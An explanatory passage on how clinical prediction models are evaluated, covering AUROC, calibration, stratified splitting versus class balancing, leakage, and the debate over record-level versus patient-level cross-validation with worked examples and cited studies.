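# Stratified splitting and class balancing in medical prediction datasets, and their effect on reported performance

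## How clinical prediction models are tested and what AUROC measures

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses measurements of a patient, such as age, blood tests or a heart tracing, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will later have some medical event. Developers build the model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then use other records to estimate how well it works. Two routine steps in preparing the records can raise or lower the model's published performance without changing its accuracy on new patients. Stratified splitting divides the records into parts that resemble one another in some trait, usually the share of sick patients. Class balancing changes that share, usually towards equal numbers of sick and healthy patients.

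Published studies of clinical prediction models very often report performance as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It was the main result in most of the studies reviewed in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, which covers models that predict lung complications around surgery.

### Training data and test data

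Developers fit a model to training data and measure its performance on test data. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction studies, recommends that test data include no participants from the training data and represent the population in whom doctors will use the model. The guideline avoids the common term "validation data" because it has two meanings. In machine learning it often means a third set of records that developers use to adjust the model's settings before the final test, while elsewhere it means the test data.

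Researchers keep test data apart from training data because a model nearly always looks better on the patients it was built from. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed this with 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients and fitted models to each, using four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten columns of random noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. In the small samples, the AUROC on the model's own training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high, because a model with many predictors and few patients fits chance patterns in those patients' data. In very large samples the excess almost disappeared. This excess is called optimism, which is the amount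 by which a model's reported performance exceeds its performance on the patients it is meant for, and reusing the training data is only one source of it.

Medical datasets add a complication because one patient often has many records. A record is one row of data, such as an ECG or a hospital visit. The invented dataset below has six patients and 14 records, and the last two columns show two ways to split it into three parts, called folds.

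| Patient | Diagnosis | Records | Patient-level split | Record-level split (one random draw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sick | A1, A2, A3 | all in fold 1 | folds 2, 1, 3 |
| B | healthy | B1, B2 | all in fold 1 | folds 3, 3 |
| C | sick | C1, C2 | all in fold 2 | folds 1, 2 |
| D | healthy | D1, D2, D3 | all in fold 2 | folds 1, 2, 1 |
| E | sick | E1, E2 | all in fold 3 | folds 3, 1 |
| F | healthy | F1, F2 | all in fold 3 | folds 2, 3 |

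The simplest test is a single split, such as training on patients A to D and testing on E and F. Collins and colleagues advise against it for most datasets because it leaves too few patients to build the model and too few to evaluate it, and because a developer who dislikes the result can draw the split again. In k-fold cross-validation, developers using the three folds above would train on two folds, test on the other, repeat until each fold has been the test data once, and average the three results. In practice k is usually 5 or 10. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests on a single patient or a single record in each round, so the example data would need six rounds if split by patient or 14 if split by record.

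In the record-level column, only patient B's records happen to stay together. When the model is tested on A2, it has already been fitted to A1 and A3, which are labelled with A's diagnosis. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, warn that a model can then reach a spuriously high score by re-identifying the person. A patient-level split prevents this by keeping all of a patient's records on the same side.

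All of these are forms of internal validation, in which training and test patients come from the same source. External validation tests a finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. *A transformer-based multi-modal fusion framework for laryngeal lesion classification using contact endoscopy* reports both. Its developers ran five-fold cross-validation, split by patient, on 6,047 throat images from 230 patients at two centres, then tested the chosen model once on 1,800 images from 70 patients at a third. Few studies include external validation. Of the studies in the systematic review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, half used k-fold cross-validation and 4% used external validation.

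### AUROC as a ranking of pairs

The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition (a case) than to a randomly chosen patient who does not (a non-case), with ties counting as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this interpretation to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* and gave a rule for calculating the AUROC. The rule compares every case with every non-case, gives 1 point if the case scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if the non-case scores higher, and then averages the points.

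Suppose a model gives two cases the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-cases the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one case and one non-case.

| | Non-case, 0.7 | Non-case, 0.3 | Non-case, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In Hanley and McNeil's larger example, one reader rated the brain scans of 58 normal and 51 diseased patients on a five-step scale of suspicion, which gives 2,958 pairs and an AUROC of 0.893.

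The "area" in the name is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To get a yes or no from the model, a doctor must choose a cut-off and treat every patient who scores at or above it as positive. Sensitivity is the share of cases at or above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of non-cases below it. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity, the share of non-cases wrongly treated as positive, as the cut-off moves from high to low. In the example, the curve rises to ½ when the cut-off reaches 0.9, moves right by ⅓ at 0.7, rises to 1 at 0.4, and moves right over the remaining ⅔. The area under it is ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × 1 = 5/6, the same number as before.

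AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Dividing all five scores by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.83, but would change the predicted risk for the sicker of the two cases from 90% to 0.9%. The ratio of cases to non-cases does not in itself affect AUROC either. If each non-case appeared ten times, 50 of 60 pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would still be 0.83.

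The AUROC does depend on which patients make up the pairs. If we remove the non-case with the score of 0.7, who might be a healthy person whose symptoms resemble the disease, all four remaining pairs are in the right order. The AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1, even though the model has not changed.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC ignores the size of the scores, so it cannot show whether the predicted probabilities are correct. Calibration measures this by comparing predicted risks with observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the outcome. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was high, at 0.91, but there were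 23% more malignant tumours than the predicted probabilities added up to. The model therefore ranked the women well but understated their risk.

At a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX classed 578 of the women as high risk, and 414 of those had a malignant tumour. Sensitivity was 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity was 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours, or 64%. Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, was 414 of 578, or 72%. It depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Prevalence was 49% here and would be far lower in most clinics that screen for cancer. The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every cut-off. The area under it, 0.89 for ADNEX, also depends on prevalence.

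Researchers disagree about what to report when an outcome is rare. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap* argues that AUROC can then hide clinically important failings and recommends adding the area under the precision-recall curve. Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC is not misleading in such data because it is meant to measure only ranking. They would add a calibration plot and a measure of clinical benefit rather than the precision-recall area. Both sides agree that AUROC should not be reported alone.

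### Stratification and class balancing

Papers use the word "balanced" for two different operations, one of which is stratification. Suppose 100 patients with one record each, 10 of them cases, are split at random into five folds of 20. In roughly four out of ten such splits, at least one fold has no cases. AUROC can't be calculated for that fold because it compares pairs of one case and one non-case. Stratification prevents this by dividing cases and non-cases among the folds separately, so that each fold gets two cases and 18 non-cases. The prevalence stays at 10%, both in every fold and overall. Wilimitis and Walsh recommend stratification for all yes-or-no outcomes and consider it necessary for rare ones.

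Class balancing changes the prevalence. Developers can drop 80 of the non-cases, copy the cases until there are 90, or create artificial cases by interpolating between real ones, as SMOTE does. They can also hand-pick which patients to include.

| Operation | Cases | Non-cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Stratification into five folds | 2 in each fold | 18 in each fold | 10% |
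| Balancing by dropping non-cases | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Balancing by copying cases | 90 records of 10 patients | 90 | 50% |

Some published papers confuse stratified splitting with class balancing. *Machine learning-based prediction of treatment outcomes and quantitative analysis of contributing factors*, a study of fertility treatment in adolescent boys, credits stratified folds with "resolving the class imbalance problem". But stratification preserves the imbalance, so if treatment failures are rare in the whole dataset, they are just as rare in every fold. Tarasyuk, Gorbenko and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of the infecting organism in peritoneal dialysis patients with acute peritonitis*, describe both operations as data balancing, but they applied them separately. They stratified the folds of their 82-patient dataset, then copied records of the rarer infections only in the training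 portion, so the test portions kept the original proportions.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital monitoring system for which only 4.4% of time windows contained an event. The developers stratified the folds but did not oversample, reasoning that copied events would inflate the predicted risks. However, they gave each event about 22 times the weight of a non-event during training, which largely removed the effect of the imbalance on the fitted model. Such weighting raises predicted risks much as copying events does, unless the model is later recalibrated.

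### Leakage and the intended patients

Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that would not be available for new patients, which distorts the test result. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* and counted 294 affected papers. In one of their medical examples, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes a less obvious form, in which models predict death during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes, such as brain death, that staff finalise only after the stay has ended. Splitting and balancing can also cause leakage if they put records of one patient, or copies of one record, in both training and test data.

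Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when a test set does not represent the patients the researchers make claims about. They cite a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. No information passes from the test set into training in this example, so "selection" may be a plainer word for the problem. Leaving out these cases still makes the reported performance too optimistic, just as removing the non-case with the score of 0.7 did, but on a larger scale.

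Every choice about splitting or balancing raises the same question of whether the test patients resemble the future patients on whom doctors will use the model. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) makes this question the basis of all testing. Its example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. If only one Manchester hospital intends to use T-MACS, a careful test on that hospital's patients is sufficient, and results from elsewhere add little. A London hospital that wants to adopt the same model needs its own test, because the Manchester test doesn't show how well the model works on London patients.

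Data should usually be split by patient, since most models are for people whose diagnosis nobody yet knows. But a device might first collect labelled recordings from its wearer and then monitor that same person, in which case a fair test would include the wearer's earlier records in the training data. Wilimitis and Walsh therefore leave the choice to the use case. Even for such a device, splitting records at random imitates real use poorly, because it also puts later recordings into training and tests on earlier ones. If one in ten patients at the clinic has the disease, and many of the others are old or have similar complaints, the same should be true of the test data, even if the developers have balanced the training data.

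## Wearable sensors: splitting by record or by patient

A few weeks of one person's movements, recorded by a phone or wearable sensor, can fill hundreds of rows, so a dataset with thousands of rows may describe only a few dozen people. In 2017 the journal *GigaScience* published a dispute over how to split such data. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued that researchers who want to diagnose new patients must split by patient (subject-wise cross-validation), and that splitting by record (record-wise cross-validation) makes models look far more accurate than they are. Two of the paper's reviewers, the mathematician Max Little and the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux, published responses. Little agreed that scores from splitting by record could mislead, but denied that splitting by patient was the solution.

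### A diagnosis from walking speed

Saeb and colleagues begin with an invented study of Parkinson's disease that measures only walking speed. It has four people with ten records each, and each person's speed is the same in all ten records.

| Diagnosis | Speed in all ten records | Prediction, split by patient | Prediction, split by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0 m/s | right | right |
| Healthy | 0.4 m/s | wrong | right |
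| Parkinson's | 0.6 m/s | wrong | right |
| Parkinson's | 0.2 m/s | right | right |

The two patients are slower on average, so a reasonable model predicts the disease from slow walking. Under a patient-level split, this model misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and its accuracy is about 50%. Under a record-level split, the training data include the other nine records from the same person as the test record. Only the slow healthy person walks at 0.4 m/s, and all nine training records at that speed are labelled "healthy", so the model classifies the tenth correctly. The same happens for the other three people, and accuracy reaches 100%. But the model has only matched four speeds to four people, and it would classify any new healthy person who walked at 0.6 m/s as having Parkinson's disease.

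Later papers call this identity confounding: the model recognises the person, as Wilimitis and Walsh warn, instead of the disease.

### The evidence of Saeb and colleagues

To measure the effect on real data, Saeb and colleagues used a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. It has 10,299 records, about 343 per person, and each record summarizes 2.56 seconds of motion-sensor data in 561 numbers. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to identify the activity, and varied the number of people and cross-validation folds.

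| People and folds | Error, split by person | Error, split by record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 folds | 27% | about 2% |
| 30 people, 2 folds | 9% | about 2% |
| 30 people, 30 folds | about 7% | about 2% |

The 27% error is partly due to a lack of training data, because with two people and two folds the model trains on one person and is tested on the other. With all 30 people and 30 folds, splitting by person still gives more than three times the error of splitting by record.

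The labels in this non-clinical dataset are six activities, and everyone performed all of them, so recognising the person does not reveal the label, unlike in the walking-speed example. A record-level split gives the model a weaker advantage, because the training data include examples of how each person in the test set walks or sits. The experiment therefore shows that splitting a person's records between training and test data can greatly lower the measured error, but it does not show identity confounding in a diagnosis.

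For diagnosis, Saeb and colleagues turned to simulated data. They generated the value *y* of feature *n* in record *r* of person *s* from this equation:

*y*(*s*, *r*, *n*) = *a*·*β*(*s*) + *b*·*u*(*s*, *n*) + *c*·*v*(*s*, *r*, *n*) + *d*·*ε*(*n*)

| Term | What it represents | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| *a*·*β* | Effect of the disease | *β* is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people; with *a* = 0.5, the disease raises every feature by 1 |
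| *b*·*u* | The person's own traits | One random draw per person and feature, the same in all of that person's records |
| *c*·*v* | Variation within a person | A new random draw for every record |
| *d*·*ε* | Common background | One random draw per feature, the same for everybody; *d* = 0.1 |

All random draws came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each simulated dataset had between 4 and 32 people, half of them patients, with 10 features and 100 records per person. The researchers varied *b* and *c* between 0 and 2, trained random forests on half the data and tested them on the other half. They also measured each model's true error on ten further simulated people.

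The gap between the two methods was widest when there were few people and their traits varied a lot (a large *b*). With *b* at 2, the differences between people outweigh the effect of the disease, so a new person is hard to diagnose. But when there are only four people, the same differences give each one a distinct profile, which keeps the record-level error low. As the number of people grows, the profiles become harder to tell apart and the gap narrows, although it had not closed at 32 people. The patient-level error stayed close to the true error throughout, while the record-level error was far too low.

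Saeb and colleagues also reviewed published studies that used wearable sensors or smartphones to predict clinical outcomes. Their search returned 369 papers, of which they screened the first 200 and kept 62. Of these, 28 (45%) had split by record and 34 by person. Among the 47 papers from which they could extract an accuracy, the median error was 5.60% for those that split by record and 13.00% for those that split by person. The two groups had similar median citation counts, at 9 and 10.5. The papers predicted different outcomes from different sensors, so the split may not explain the whole difference in error, but the difference is in the same direction as in the simulation.

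### Little's objection

Little's response appears in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, which also contains Varoquaux's comments and a reply from Saeb and colleagues. Little starts from the assumption behind ordinary cross-validation that training and test records are independent draws from the same distribution. Saeb and colleagues hold that sensor data break this assumption because one person's records depend on each other. Little describes a kind of data in which records cluster by person but still satisfy the assumption.

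This mixture model generates each record by picking a person at random and then drawing a value from that person's own distribution. One person's voice might vary around a pitch of 120 hertz and another's around 200, but once we know who is speaking, that person's recordings are independent of one another. If researchers split such records at random, the training and test sets contain the same mixture of people and so have the same distribution, whereas splitting by person puts different people in each set and makes the distributions differ. On this account, the patient-level split violates the assumption that both sets have the same distribution, so its error estimate is the less trustworthy of the two.

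Little uses voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease to support the model. For the feature shown, the distribution of each person's values differed significantly from that of everyone else's. Successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06.

The mismatch could also harm the model. If one patient is the only example of some form of the disease, removing all of that patient's records removes part of the pattern that the model needs. The model then underfits, missing real structure in the data, and its error rises. Little therefore suggests that the gap Saeb and colleagues found may exist because the patient-level error is too high, rather than because the record-level error is too low. The two explanations can't be distinguished by the size of the gap. Little adds that testing on one person at a time gives very variable results,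 because people differ so much and studies include so few of them.

More broadly, Little argues that the problem is a model's reliance on a confounder, a trait that happens to go along with the diagnosis, and that researchers should find the confounder and deal with it rather than try to fix cross-validation. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can separate the groups by age alone, because many sensor features change with age. It will do so just as well under a patient-level split, and readers might then trust the result because the researchers followed the recommended procedure. Little suggests splitting the data both by record and by patient, and treating an unexpected difference between the results as a warning that identity may be confounding the predictions.

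### Varoquaux's position and the reply

Varoquaux agrees with Little that changing the split can measure a confounder's effect but cannot remove it, and may cause underfitting. Varoquaux however sides with Saeb and colleagues on which split to use, because the intended use of a clinical model should decide how researchers test it.

The argument uses the formula *y* = *f*(*X*, *Z*) + *e*, where *y* is the outcome, *X* the measurements, *Z* the confounder (in this case, which person the record comes from) and *e* random noise. Cross-validation estimates the average error on future data, and the appropriate average depends on how the model will be used. If the model is for new patients, their values of *Z* will be absent from its training data, so the average must run over people, and each person's records must stay on one side of the split. If the model forecasts the course of a known patient's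 illness, its training data already includes that patient's value of *Z*. The average is then conditional on the person, and each person's records should appear on both sides, with the later ones in the test set.

Varoquaux gives two examples from brain imaging in which *Z* is another trait. One team wanted to know whether a model for diagnosing autism would work at new hospitals, so it left out whole sites at a time. Another team predicted people's ages from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement alters the images, so the team tested its model on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. Training on such a subset as well would have wasted data and produced a weaker model.

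Varoquaux also warns against leave-one-out cross-validation, since a test set of one gives a poor measure of error. The usual recommendation is to hold out 10% to 20% of the data and repeat the split many times. Researchers can do this while splitting by patient, by holding out several patients at once, which partly answers Little's worry about variable results.

In their reply, Saeb and colleagues say that with a small dataset and a record-level split, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length, or from any other stable feature that identifies the person. They accept that forecasting in known patients requires earlier records of the same patient, but say a random split is wrong there too, because it lets the model use a patient's future to predict the past. They also concede that a patient-level split can overstate performance if developers try many settings and keep those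 that do best on the test patients, which in effect uses the test data for training. They nevertheless maintain their main objection to record-level splits.

### Which claims hold for new patients

*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) gives a criterion for judging these claims. Ordinary cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of error, even when records are correlated, if the test records relate to the training records in the same way as future records will. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) extends the criterion to any model and any measure of error that averages over records.

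Little is therefore right that a record-level split can be valid even when records cluster by person. In the mixture model, a random split correctly estimates the error on further records from the same people, but not on records from a new patient, who is not part of the mixture. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this by simulating Little's model. The simulation gave each of 20 people a personal average and drew that person's records independently around it. The disease had no effect on any feature, so no model could diagnose a new person better than by chance. With a record-level split, a random forest still reached an AUROC of 0.89. That figure may be accurate for more recordings of the same 20 people, but it does not apply to new patients.

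The mismatch that Little found between each person and the rest is also real, but a clinic will face it with every new patient, so a test should include it.

The underfitting argument is partly right. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on only 80% of the patients, whereas the finished model can train on all of them, so a patient-level split tends to understate the finished model's performance. With few patients the shortfall can be large, as the fall in error from 27% to 7% in the activity experiment suggests. Researchers can reduce the shortfall by using more patients or more folds. Adding the test patient's own records to the training data also lowers the error, but in the clinic the model won't have been trained on the patient's records.

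Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, predicted symptom severity using the dataset behind Little's example, which has 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease. A linear model explained about 10% of the variation in severity with a record-level split, but did no better with a patient-level split than predicting the average severity for everybody. A random forest, which can fit more complicated patterns, did worse still, so the linear model's simplicity does not explain this failure. This rules out only one kind of underfitting, however. Some kinds of patient might still be missing from the training data, which was Little's concern, and 42 people may be too few for any model.

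The age example holds fully, because neither a patient-level split nor a record-level split corrects for a difference in age between patients and healthy people.

Little's advice to fix the confounder itself works better for age than for identity. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021) describes one way to do this, causal bootstrapping, which Little later developed with Badawy. It resamples the training records with weights, using knowledge of how the data arose, to imitate a dataset without the confounding. This can work for age if the dataset includes both older healthy people and younger patients. But each person in a diagnostic dataset usually has only one diagnosis, and weighting the records can't produce a healthy version of a patient, so it can't separate identity from diagnosis. Researchers can instead recruit more people, which makes individuals harder to recognise, and ensure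 that no one appears in both the training and the test data.

### Forecasting in known patients

When a device already has a wearer's earlier records, a patient-level split withholds information that the model will have in use, so Little's criticism about underfitting applies in full. But a random split can still overstate performance. Yuval and Rosset consider data in which records from the same person or the same day resemble each other. A random split puts records from one day in both training and test data, but in use the model must predict for a future day, so ordinary cross-validation is too optimistic even though the person is known. Yuval and Rosset propose estimating this bias by simulation and correcting for it, though splitting by time is simpler where the data allow it.

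*Take it Personally* (2026), a study that detects emotions in daily life from an optical pulse sensor, tests for several uses side by side. One test leaves out a whole person at a time. Another splits each person's data by date, in whole days, and compares three kinds of training data:

- other people's data only, as for a new user ("cold start");
- other people's data and the user's own first days ("general");
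- the user's own first days only ("personal").

Researchers who build cuffless blood-pressure monitors still disagree about whether to split by record or by patient. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026) puts data from every wearer in both the training and the test set for its main comparisons. The paper argues that whether a split causes leakage depends on what the researchers claim, and that this split is fair for comparing models within a defined group. That is consistent with Yuval and Rosset's condition, as long as nobody reads the results as accuracy for new wearers, which the paper addresses in three separate analyses.

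Even with a correct split, test results can overstate how well a forecasting model predicts, because people tend to change little over time. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, studied models that predict daily stress or happiness from a phone's location data. For some measures of mood, always predicting each person's own average explains over 80% of the variation in the whole group. A model can therefore score well just by identifying the user and predicting that person's average.

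DeMasi and colleagues propose a measure called user lift, the error of that personal guess minus the error of the model. They trained a separate model for each person in two public datasets. In one task, predicting whether a student would have a stressful day, the personal guess was wrong 29.19% of the time and the model 29.09%. User lift was not significantly above zero in any of the six tasks. They tested on one held-out day at a time and trained on days before and after it, which should have favoured the models if anything. About 77% of the studies in their literature review made no comparison with a personal guess.

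### A permutation test for identity confounding

The simulations of 2017 could show that identity confounding was possible, but their results depended on made-up data. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test for real datasets. It reassigns the diagnoses at random among the people, so that they no longer have anything to do with the disease, and checks how well a model can still predict them. The test has five steps:

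1. Split the records at random into a training half and a test half, so that most people have records in both.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of one person's records the same new diagnosis.
3. Train a model on the training records with the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Calculate its AUROC on the test records, counting the shuffled diagnoses as the truth.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (the researchers used 1,000 shuffles) and collect the AUROCs.

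Their illustration has eight people with two records each, one for training and one for testing. One shuffle might look like this:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis | case | case | case | case | non-case | non-case | non-case | non-case |
| Shuffled diagnosis | case | non-case | non-case | case | case | non-case | non-case | case |

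Person 2 has the disease, but both of their records are now labelled "non-case". Signs of the disease no longer help the model. It can still predict the label of person 2's test record by matching it to their training record. If the features do not identify people, the shuffled AUROCs centre on 0.5. If the AUROCs centre well above 0.5, the model can score that highly just by recognising people.

The researchers also test whether the model detects the disease as well as the person, by comparing the AUROC under the true diagnoses with the AUROCs collected under shuffled diagnoses. If only a few shuffles give an AUROC at least as high, the model has probably picked up some sign of the disease.

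Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to three Parkinson's disease datasets. Two were public and contained voice recordings from 32 and 40 people. The third came from mPower, a smartphone study in which participants recorded their voices and tapped on the screen. The shuffled AUROCs were well above 0.5 in all three. Datta and Miranda Soberanis later found that the true AUROC in the 32-person dataset fell from 0.892 to 0.693 when they split by patient.

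The clearest result came from the voices of 22 men in mPower, 11 with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, who had each made at least 100 recordings. The researchers had matched the two groups by age so that a model could not simply tell old from young. In the 2017 version of the work, a record-level split with the true diagnoses gave an AUROC of 0.952, which would normally count as excellent. With shuffled diagnoses the median was 0.954, and 58% of the shuffles scored at least as high as the true diagnoses. The model was recognising the men by their voices, or perhaps by the background noise in their homes, and there was no evidence that it detected the disease. For tapping, the shuffled AUROCs were also high, but only 1.4% of them reached the true one, so the model had found some sign of the disease.

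Underfitting, Little's rival explanation, can make a patient-level score too low, but it cannot raise a record-level score to 0.95 when the diagnoses are random. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found underfitting. With a patient-level split of the 22 tapping participants, the evidence that the model detected the disease was weaker and varied between splits, but it became much stronger with 290 people who had fewer recordings each. For voice, there was no evidence that the patient-level models detected the disease, even with 240 people. In both tasks, the shuffled AUROCs were lower with larger groups, as the simulation by Saeb and colleagues had predicted.

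A high shuffled AUROC does not measure how far the true AUROC is inflated, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. In one of the 2017 simulations, the data contained strong signals of both the disease and the person's identity. The test detected identity confounding, but the AUROC was only slightly higher when splitting by record (0.97) than by patient (0.95), because the disease was easy to recognise anyway. In another simulation, people differed only in whether they had the disease, and the shuffled AUROCs still had a median of 0.55. The test also requires each person to have a single diagnosis, so it does not apply directly to the activity data of Saeb and colleagues, or to patients whose illness varies between mild and severe.

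Other researchers have since used the test. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports a study of children's movements in which models trained to identify individual children were always correct. When the researchers then shuffled the diagnoses by child, accuracy with record-level splitting stayed above chance, so they attributed the inflated record-level results to the models recognizing individual children.

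Splitting by patient removes identity confounding, but as Saeb and colleagues conceded in their reply, developers may still try several models on a few patients and report the best. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) adapts the shuffling to this problem. Alve splits by patient, shuffles the diagnoses, and repeats the entire analysis after each shuffle, including the choice among candidate models. In simulated data with no real effect, choosing among eight models and then shuffling only for the chosen model gave a false positive in 24% of trials. Repeating the choice after every shuffle reduced this to 4%, close to the intended 5%.

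Alve then tested two real datasets, choosing the model in advance. Wrist-sensor data from 55 people, 23 of them with depression, gave an AUROC of 0.928, and none of 201 shuffles reached that. Smartphone data from 38 students, 7 of whom had symptoms of depression, gave 0.636, and 9 of 57 shuffles matched or exceeded that. Redrawing the patient-level folds in the student data produced AUROCs from roughly 0.62 to 0.82, which supports Little's warning about small groups.

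## Repeated hop tests and EEG segments: how large the inflation is

Several studies have tested the same models on real patient data with both record-level and patient-level splits to measure how much the record-level split inflates performance. They used hop tests, oxygen readings from newborns, EEG recordings and brain scans, and the inflation varied with the model, the patients and the condition.

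### Hop trials after knee surgery

In *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (2026), Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger studied 72 people whose knee ligament had been surgically reconstructed 6 to 24 months earlier. Each person hopped sideways on one leg between two force plates while cameras tracked the movement. Each completed 5 to 10 valid trials, for a total of 623. The models predicted from a single trial whether the person feared another injury. The labels came from one questionnaire item, with which 36 people agreed and 36 disagreed. All of a person's trials therefore have the same label, so a model that recognises the person can also predict the label.

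The researchers compared four cross-validation designs:

| Design | Test data in each round | Model settings |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified 10-fold | A tenth of the trials, whoever they belong to | Fixed |
| Group 3-fold | All trials from a third of the people | Fixed |
| Leave one participant out | All trials from one person | Fixed |
| Nested | All trials from one person | Chosen in each round by group 3-fold cross-validation on the other 71 people |

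Stratification does not keep a person's trials together, because it uses only the labels. It divides the 301 high-fear trials evenly among the ten folds, about 30 to each, and does the same with the 322 low-fear trials. If a person has nine trials and one is in the test fold, about seven of the other eight will be in the training data on average. The chance that none of them will be is about one in a hundred million. Researchers who want folds with equal class proportions and no shared people can assign whole people to folds instead of individual trials.

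Karbalaie and colleagues tested ten classifiers, six of which combine many decision trees, including extra trees and random forest. The table gives each classifier's accuracy over all trials, and the last column shows the stratified accuracy minus the leave-one-out accuracy. Always guessing "low fear" would give an accuracy of 0.52.

| Classifier | Stratified 10-fold | Group 3-fold | Leave one participant out | Nested | Gap |
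|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| AdaBoost | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
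| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The gap depends heavily on how flexible the classifier is. The k-nearest neighbours method gives a trial the label of the most similar training trials, which are often the same person's other hops. Extra trees can set aside a small region of the data for each person. Logistic regression draws one straight boundary through everybody's trials, so it is much less able to memorise individuals. Karbalaie and colleagues write that the two linear methods changed by no more than 0.03, but their own results show changes of 0.07 and 0.06.

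A shortage of training data, the rival explanation Little raised in the 2017 dispute, accounts for only a small part of the inflation. Leaving out one person still leaves 71 for training. Group 3-fold cross-validation trains on only 48 people, yet its accuracy was on average just 0.01 lower than when one person was left out.

The ranking of the classifiers changed too, although k-nearest neighbours came first or joint first under both the stratified and the leave-one-out design. When the researchers held out whole people, XGBoost fell from third place to joint fifth, and quadratic discriminant analysis rose from joint seventh to joint third. These moves mean little, because the ten leave-one-out accuracies lie between 0.63 and 0.69, and with 72 people a difference of a few hundredths can easily be chance. It matters more that the gap between the best and worst classifiers shrank from 0.21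 to 0.06. A developer who relied on the stratified results would have picked extra trees over logistic regression for an advantage that almost disappears in new patients.

The study's formal analysis of rankings compares only the leave-one-out and nested designs. It ranks the ten classifiers separately for each person and averages the ranks. The averages ranged from 5.19 to 6.06, close to the 5.5 expected if no classifier were better than the others. They barely differed between the two designs, and accuracy differed by no more than 0.02. The leave-one-out models had fixed settings, so their results were free of the optimism that comes from tuning a model on its test data, which nested cross-validation is meant to remove.

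### One outcome per patient, many daily measurements

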